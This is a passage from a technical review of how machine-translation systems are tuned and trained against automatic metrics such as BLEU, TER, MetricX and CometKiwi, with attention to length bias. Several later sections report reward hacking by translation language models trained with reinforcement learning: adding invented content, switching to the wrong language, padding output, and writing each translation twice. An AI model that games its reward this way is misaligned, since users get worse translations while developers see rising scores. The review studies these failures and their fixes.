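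The BLEU scores for Arabic news are identical on the tuning and test sets for all seven objectives, probably because of a copying error, so the corresponding test results are doubtful.

### Pareto optimality

Any weighted sum requires a developer to decide in advance how much weight to give TER relative to BLEU. Duh, Sudoh and colleagues (2012) tried to avoid that decision in *Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives* by using Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. A translation is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.

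A weighted sum cannot find every such translation. Consider three candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | BLEU | TER | (TER − BLEU)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 34 | 56 | 11 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 10 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, since each gain in BLEU comes with a worse TER. But no choice of weights ranks B first, because B beats A only if BLEU has more than 60% of the total weight and beats C only if BLEU has less than 40%. If A is too terse and C is wordy, a weighted sum will still favor one of them, even though B might be the best compromise.

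Duh and colleagues adapted pairwise ranking optimization to this idea. In each round, their program finds the Pareto-optimal candidates for every sentence and trains the classifier to rank them above the rest. It keeps the weights from each round and returns those that are Pareto-optimal on the whole tuning set. The developer then chooses among the resulting pairs of scores instead of guessing beforehand how to weight the metrics.

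They compared the Pareto method with weighted sums on a Chinese-English system, running each method five times for 20 rounds. For every result from the weighted sums, the Pareto method had one at least as good on both metrics. But the improvements were small, and all the plotted results were within about 2 BLEU points and 1 TER point of one another. The plotted TER is around 30%, which is implausibly good for a system with a BLEU score of about 16, so the scale may be wrong.

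These results come from the tuning set. Duh and colleagues say that trends on the test set were similar but do not report those results, and they leave human evaluation to future work. They also do not report output lengths. Because the method offers a choice of settings, a developer who knew the length ratio of each could rule out those whose output is too short.

The method can also help with a metric that is hard to tune to. Duh and colleagues combined BLEU with RIBES, a metric of word order, on English-Japanese scientific abstracts. Tuning to RIBES alone stopped improving after three rounds. Tuning to both metrics reached a slightly higher RIBES score, 0.685 against 0.68, because the search could pass through lower RIBES scores and recover later. A second metric can therefore improve the search even when it doesn't correct a bias in the first.

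### A human test of combined objectives

In *Multi-Metric Optimization Using Ensemble Tuning*, Sankaran, Sarkar and Duh (2013) gave each metric its own set of weights. Their Arabic-English system mixed the sets while translating. After each round, the program updated each set for its own metric and then adjusted the proportions of the mixture.

In an ordinary sum of metrics, a metric dominates when its scores vary more between candidates, as TER's did in He and Way's Chinese-English task. A high average score gives a metric no advantage, because adding a constant to one metric never changes which system wins. The argument that a sum can suppress a metric with low scores, such as BLEU at around 0.3 when RIBES is typically between 0.7 and 0.8, is therefore not quite right.

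With this method, adding TER to BLEU lowered the BLEU score from 36.1 to 35.7 on a test set with four references, and from 37.2 to 36.3 on one with a single reference. The combination of BLEU, METEOR and RIBES scored higher, at 36.4 and 37.4.

Sankaran and colleagues chose that three-metric system for a human test. They took 100 random sentences of at least 15 words and had three people edit the translations to match the references as closely as possible, without knowing which system had produced each translation. The three-metric system had an HTER of 34.6%, compared with 36.1% for the system tuned to BLEU and 37.0% for the one tuned to METEOR.

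This is the best human evidence here for combining metrics, but it has little bearing on TER minus BLEU, because the winning combination did not include TER. The ensemble itself could also have helped, since mixing several sets of weights may improve translations even if all of them were tuned to BLEU. Sankaran and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

The editors could not read Arabic and were aiming for the reference's wording, so they may have changed correct paraphrases and removed correct details that the reference lacked. This would favour output close to the reference in both wording and length. The sample of 100 sentences is also small.

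### When a second metric protects

A second metric prevents length gaming only if its score gets worse when the system exploits the first metric. It must also have enough weight for that loss to outweigh the gain, and it must detect damage that the first metric misses. The table shows how these conditions apply to BLEU and TER.

| Change to the output | BLEU | TER | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
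| Adding useless words to short output where the reference has no words to pair with them | Slightly better | Worse | Worse |
| Adding useless words to short output where they fill gaps | Slightly better | Unchanged | Slightly better |
| Making one sentence too short and another too long by the same amount | No brevity penalty | Usually worse | Usually worse |
| Leaving out words that match nothing, from output at the reference length | Slightly worse | Unchanged or better | Slightly worse or better |

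TER is a good guard against the length errors that BLEU misses by pooling lengths across sentences. In the earlier example of two 20-word references with outputs of 25 and 15 words, BLEU applies no brevity penalty. TER counts at least five deletions in the long output and five insertions in the short one, so it cannot be better than 25%.

BLEU does less to offset TER's bias toward short output. In the earlier calculation, removing unmatched words equal to 25.8% of the reference length lowered BLEU by at most about 5%. For a system with a BLEU score of 30, this is about 1.4 points, or 0.7 in the combined objective. If the system at the same time removed surplus words equal to even 2% of the reference length, TER would improve by 2 points, enough to improve the combined objective despite the loss of over a quarter of the text.

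A real system cannot pick out the unmatched words so precisely, and removing good words by mistake would worsen both scores much more. Still, the example helps explain why output tuned to BLEU plus TER was 4% to 10% too short in He and Way's experiments.

The two metrics also share a larger weakness because they only match words. If the reference has "plant" and the output has "factory", both treat the correct word as an error, so the system gains little in either score by keeping it. Both also treat a missing "not" like any other missing word, except that BLEU also loses matches on the longer n-grams around it. A system could improve both scores by leaving out such words, and the gain in both would then be weak evidence that the translation had improved.

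METEOR is more independent in this respect because it can accept synonyms, and RIBES adds a separate check on word order. But a metric with different weaknesses can introduce its own length bias, as METEOR does. Developers who combine several rewards to train language models have the same problem.

### How often researchers report a second metric

A second metric can also help researchers evaluate a finished system, even if they tuned it to BLEU alone. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) surveyed 769 papers and found that researchers had become less likely to use a second metric, such as TER or METEOR. Overall, 74.3% of the papers relied on BLEU alone, with no human evaluation, and the share rose to 82.1% for 2019 and 2020.

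The survey covers evaluation, so it doesn't show how many researchers tuned to a combination of metrics. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics proposed during the decade, but 89% of them had not been used in any other translation paper from the survey's conferences. They suspect that researchers kept using BLEU to compare their scores with earlier work, or because differences in BLEU seemed easier to interpret.

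They also show how much length can affect a BLEU score reported alone. When they replaced one sentence in a Japanese-English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. That drop implies that the original output had roughly 27,000 words, so TER would have risen by more than 30 points. A reader who saw only the two BLEU scores would conclude that the second system was much worse throughout. The reader could have found the cause from the length ratio, which the standard scoring program prints next to the BLEU score, but Marie and colleagues found that papers rarely include it.

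## Length bias in learned metrics and training rewards

Developers can game BLEU and TER through length because both formulas count words. Newer metrics instead use neural networks to predict human ratings, and developers now use these metrics to choose among a system's candidate translations and to train the system itself. The newer metrics also have length biases, although the direction depends on the metric. Some of the worst failures involve output in the wrong language more than length.

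### Learned metrics

A learned metric starts as a neural network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. Its developers then train it to approximate human ratings of translations. Its input is the translation together with the source sentence, a reference, or both. Metrics that need no reference are called quality-estimation (QE) metrics. BLEURT and COMET use references, CometKiwi does not, and MetricX can work either way.

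Many of the ratings follow MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark each error and deduct 1 point for a minor one and 5 for a major one, up to 25 points. Some developers skip the special training and prompt a large language model to list errors as an annotator would.

Learned metrics can give credit for "factory" when the reference has "plant", but nobody can work out by hand how an extra word changes the score. Researchers therefore have to find length bias by experiment.

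### Two ways to optimize a learned metric

The first way leaves the translation system unchanged. The system produces many candidates for a sentence, perhaps 128, and a program keeps the one with the best QE score. A metric that needs a reference can also choose the translation if the candidates serve as references. This method is called minimum Bayes risk decoding, and Dyer and colleagues' 2009 system used it.

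The second way is reinforcement learning, with the metric as the reward. A common method samples a group of translations of the same sentence and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

*DeepTrans* (2025) recounts that early researchers used BLEU as the reward and later ones used COMET. Text-matching rewards are still used. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) describes a legal translation system trained directly on chrF, which compares sequences of characters.

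### Length bias in quality estimation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, a study they revised in 2026, measured length bias in QE metrics. They define it separately for each length l:

bias at length l = average predicted quality at length l − true quality

A metric has a length bias if it gives lower scores to longer translations of equal quality. One test for this bias used professional translations from English into ten languages, which were assumed to be free of errors. The first segment of each document (one or two sentences) was scored, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five.

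All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores in every language. On a 100-point scale, the average drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, depending on the language. A judge built on the language model Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, 13.5 points.

Part of the drop may be reasonable. MQM adds up errors, so longer texts lose more points on average, and a metric that allows for possible errors in each segment should predict a lower total for five segments than for one. A minor error takes off 4 points on this scale, so a metric that assigned a 25% chance of one minor error to each of the four added segments would lower its score by 4 points. Zhang and colleagues allow for some decline of this kind but consider the observed drops far too large, which is convincing for the drop of 13.5 points but less so for the drop of 4.

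This test is also less relevant to optimization, where all candidates translate the same source. To test that case, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations and paired a shorter version with a longer one. They kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. The table shows how often each metric scored the shorter version higher, with ties counting as half.

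| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX, without reference | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET, without reference | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With around 900 pairs in each translation direction, a result within about three points of 50% could easily be chance. Only MetricX, CometKiwi and Gemini show a clear bias. MetricX and CometKiwi are each biased towards short output in one direction, and Gemini is biased towards long output in both.

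These averages understate the effect for pairs with larger length gaps, because most pairs differed by fewer than 20 tokens (words or parts of words). When the published counts for translation into English are pooled, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 53% of pairs with a gap under 20 tokens, 69% with a gap of 20 to 40, and 71% with a gap of 40 to 60. A program that picks candidate translations by CometKiwi score could therefore shorten English output noticeably if the candidates varied a lot in length.

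Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX's penalty for longer passages to its training data, in which long passages without errors are rare. A larger network did not reduce the penalty. In translation from English, the preference for shorter versions was 51.6% for the smallest MetricX model and 54.7% for the largest.

To correct this, they trained the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied the prediction by the length. This reduced the drop for passages of more than three segments, and the metric's agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. They did not report whether it also removed the preference for shorter versions of the same text. It might not, because multiplying by length still gives the longer of two versions a worse score when their predicted error rates are the same.

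Supplying a reference also reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference provides a guide to how long a good translation should be, which BLEU's brevity penalty uses explicitly.

### Choosing candidates by metric

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used many different metrics to select among them. They compared the results with greedy output, where the model takes the most probable next token at each step. The scores are averages over 14 language pairs, and lower is better for MetricX and TER.

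| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 26.4 | 63.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 18.1 | 75.7 |
| MetricX, without reference | 0.90 | 84.4 | 17.6 | 75.3 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 27.1 | 62.3 |
| TER | 1.74 | 81.9 | 25.6 | 59.7 |

Selecting translations by MetricX more than halved the predicted errors. Scores from XCOMET, another learned metric, also improved, while BLEU and TER scores got much worse. The usual explanation would be that BLEU and TER were only penalising good paraphrases.

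Professional raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs and generally found selection by a single learned metric no better than greedy output. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese-English. It tended to make translations from and into widely used languages more fluent but less accurate. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet. The greedy translation was correct, but MetricX and XCOMET both gave a higher score to one that read "don't have it in stock yet".

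That mistranslation has 21 words and the greedy one has 13, but its fault is the invented detail, not the length. Kovacs and colleagues published no output lengths, so it is unclear whether a length bias contributed to the results. They note that earlier studies found gains from single-metric selection, and they suspect those gains were mostly in fluency, which newer models already have.

Averaging the rankings from several metrics worked better. The best combination, which included sentence-level BLEU and TER along with learned metrics, chose translations with significantly fewer errors than greedy output. The word-matching metrics may not have been essential, since a similar combination without them did better on some types of text and worse on others.

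The disagreement with the raters makes evaluation harder, because a second learned metric is not an independent check. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found that optimizing one metric also distorts the scores of related metrics, which then agree less well with human judgement. More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that every variant of the method it tested overfitted its metric, and that larger pools of candidates created more opportunities for overfitting.

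In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that a human ranking would replace it. The final evaluation, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), used professional annotators and source documents of several paragraphs. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues found is a greater concern for any automatic score when texts are longer.

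Participants have since looked for selection methods that are harder to exploit. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that selecting translations by a round-robin vote among candidates agreed much better with human judgement than standard selection by metric.

### Rewards that rise as translations get worse

Selection can only pick from what the system already produces, but reinforcement learning can teach the system to produce more of whatever the metric scores too highly. Some of the resulting exploits depend directly on length.

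He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained translation models with QE metrics as the reward. They sampled eight translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. In their example, a correct English translation of a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky received a reward of 2.84. The same translation followed by five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, received 5.60, and a translation into German received 4.58.

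Such errors were rare at first, but once they earned high rewards they spread quickly in later rounds. In three of four settings with one of the QE metrics, the reward kept rising while BLEURT fell. The worst case was a model for Ukrainian, Czech and English, whose BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. Its COMET score rose by 2.4 points, so COMET, which is closely related to the reward, did not reflect the damage. The model's main fault was output in the wrong language.

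He et al. fixed this by rejecting any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source fell outside a set range. BLEURT then rose to 65.9. They applied both rules together, so it isn't clear how much the length rule contributed.

Professional translators compared a model's output before and after training with both rules. They rated the trained model's output equal or better in 92.5% of English-Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese-English ones. They did not see output from training without the rules, which had also improved BLEURT in that setting, so the test supports QE rewards in general more than it supports the length rule.

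*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports a clearer case of length gaming. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of translations, one marked as better than the other. Some of the resulting systems had good BLEURT scores although their output was repetitive and more than 1.5 times as long as the references. Their COMET scores were lower than before training. The exploit occurred even though BLEURT compares the output with a reference. Keeping the model closer to its original state prevented the exploit.

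BLEU would have penalized such output heavily. If a translation is 1.5 times the reference length and the extra words match nothing, its n-gram precisions fall by a third.

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on length. Its reward for training models to translate among about a hundred languages was MetricX, used without references. A very small model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference, and the second copy looked like a perfectly matching reference in the metric's input.

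Larger models did not do this, but they exploited the rewards in other ways. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model trained with different rewards. The references averaged 62.0 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Output tokens | Share of reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 134% |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40.0 | 64% |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 127% |
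| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 105% |

The 40-token average may mostly reflect the change of language rather than severe shortening, since some languages need far fewer tokens than others for the same content. The output was already too long before training on MetricX, and with the language check in place, training shortened it only slightly.

Word alignment, the last component, pairs each source token with an output token of similar meaning. If m is the number of source tokens, n the number of output tokens and k the number of pairs, the full reward is:

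reward = MetricX + 20 × 2k / (m + n), if the language is right

reward = −25, if it is wrong

Suppose a 20-token source has a 20-token translation with 18 pairs. The alignment score is 36/40, or 0.9. Adding 20 unpaired tokens to the translation lowers the score to 36/60, or 0.6, and reduces the reward by 6 points, more than MQM deducts for a major error. Leaving out half the translation, and half the pairs with it, also lowers the score to 0.6.

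The language check alone raised xCOMET from 65.7 to 70.8 in translation out of the main test languages, while BLEU fell from 15.7 to 12.4. Adding word alignment raised BLEU to 18.1 and left xCOMET almost unchanged at 70.3, so a large change in length affected BLEU but barely affected xCOMET. Length can't explain all of the 5.7-point rise in BLEU, however. Removing the surplus tokens would account for about 3 points if they matched nothing and stood at the ends of sentences. BLEU had also fallen in the first step, when the output became slightly shorter, so training on MetricX must have moved the wording away from the references as well.

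For Azerbaijani-Portuguese, people preferred the fully trained model in 42% of blind comparisons with the model before training and rated the two equal in 34%. For English-Kannada, they preferred the fully trained model in 51% and rated the two equal in 39%. They did not compare versions with and without word alignment, so it is unknown whether the shorter output is better for readers.

### BLEU plus a learned metric

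Other developers protect a learned reward by adding BLEU to it. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained language models to reason about a sentence before translating it. Their reward first checks that the model has marked off its reasoning and its translation correctly:

reward = 1 + BLEU + CometKiwi, if the format is correct

reward = −3, if it is not

BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 1 here, and the two metrics have equal weight. Feng and colleagues compared this combination with each metric alone, starting from the same seven-billion-parameter model.

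| Task | Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Chinese | None | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| | BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| | CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| | Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| Chinese-English | None | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
| | BLEU | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| | CometKiwi | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| | Both | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

The mixed reward produced slightly higher BLEU scores than BLEU alone and kept 70% to 75% of the gain in CometKiwi. This is a better compromise than most of those from TER minus BLEU, which usually did slightly worse on one metric than tuning to that metric directly. But from German to Chinese, a pair not in the training data, the mixed reward gave a BLEU score of 21.4, compared with 37.0 for BLEU alone.

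Feng and colleagues used no human raters, and XCOMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so higher XCOMET scores are weak evidence of better translations. They report the length of the model's whole response, including its reasoning, but not the length of the translation. The 8-point loss in BLEU from English to Chinese with CometKiwi as the reward could therefore come from freer wording, a change in length, or both.

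Later experiments have given conflicting results on how much BLEU helps. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) varied BLEU's weight in a reward that also included a learned quality model. On the paper's 100-point quality score, the learned reward alone reached 64.5 and BLEU alone 65.5. Adding BLEU to the learned reward with a weight of 0.05 gave 67.3, and a weight of 0.1 gave 66.8. These last two scores differ only slightly, but the result suggests that a small amount of BLEU can be enough.

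For Tibetan-Chinese, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the opposite. Its best reward combined a neural measure of similarity in meaning with a check on the output language, and adding BLEU made the result worse. But the experiment measured success by similarity of meaning, which favours a reward built on it. The language check made a much larger difference than adding BLEU, since removing it from the reward that combined BLEU and similarity lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.23.

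In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on two text-matching metrics, chrF++ and BLEU, was no better than training on chrF++ alone. Training on chrF++, which matches characters and words, raised the chrF++ score by 2.47 points, compared with 2.41 for the two metrics together and 1.60 for BLEU alone. Testing with chrF++ favoured the chrF++ reward, but the result fits the idea that a second metric helps little when it detects mostly the same errors.

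### Comparison with TER minus BLEU

Rewards that mix a learned metric with BLEU protect against gaming under the same conditions as TER minus BLEU, but their metrics have less in common than TER and BLEU do. The learned metric gives credit for synonyms, which BLEU and TER do not, while BLEU rewards output that matches a reference in the right language and of about the right length.

This should discourage gross padding. Suppose a translation scored with Feng and colleagues' reward has a BLEU score of 0.40 and is as long as its reference. Adding useless words at the end to make it 10% longer would lower BLEU by about 0.036, so CometKiwi would have to rise by 3.6 points on its 100-point scale to offset this. If the padding doubled the length, CometKiwi would have to rise by 20 points, more than twice what the model gained by training on CometKiwi alone.

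BLEU protects less against padding when the BLEU score is lower, as it did in TER minus BLEU. At a score of 0.05, the penalty for the same 10% of padding is equivalent to less than half a point of CometKiwi. BLEU therefore gives little protection for poor translations into languages with little training data, and He et al. saw their worst failures in a setting with little data.

None of these experiments shows that adding BLEU to the reward corrected the length of the translations. The best evidence that an added component can correct length comes from word alignment, which brought output from 127% of the reference length to 105%. Word alignment penalizes missing and surplus words directly, so it works more like a length control than a second measure of quality. Unlike BLEU, it also needs no reference translations, which are scarce for many of the languages where learned rewards fail most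 badly.
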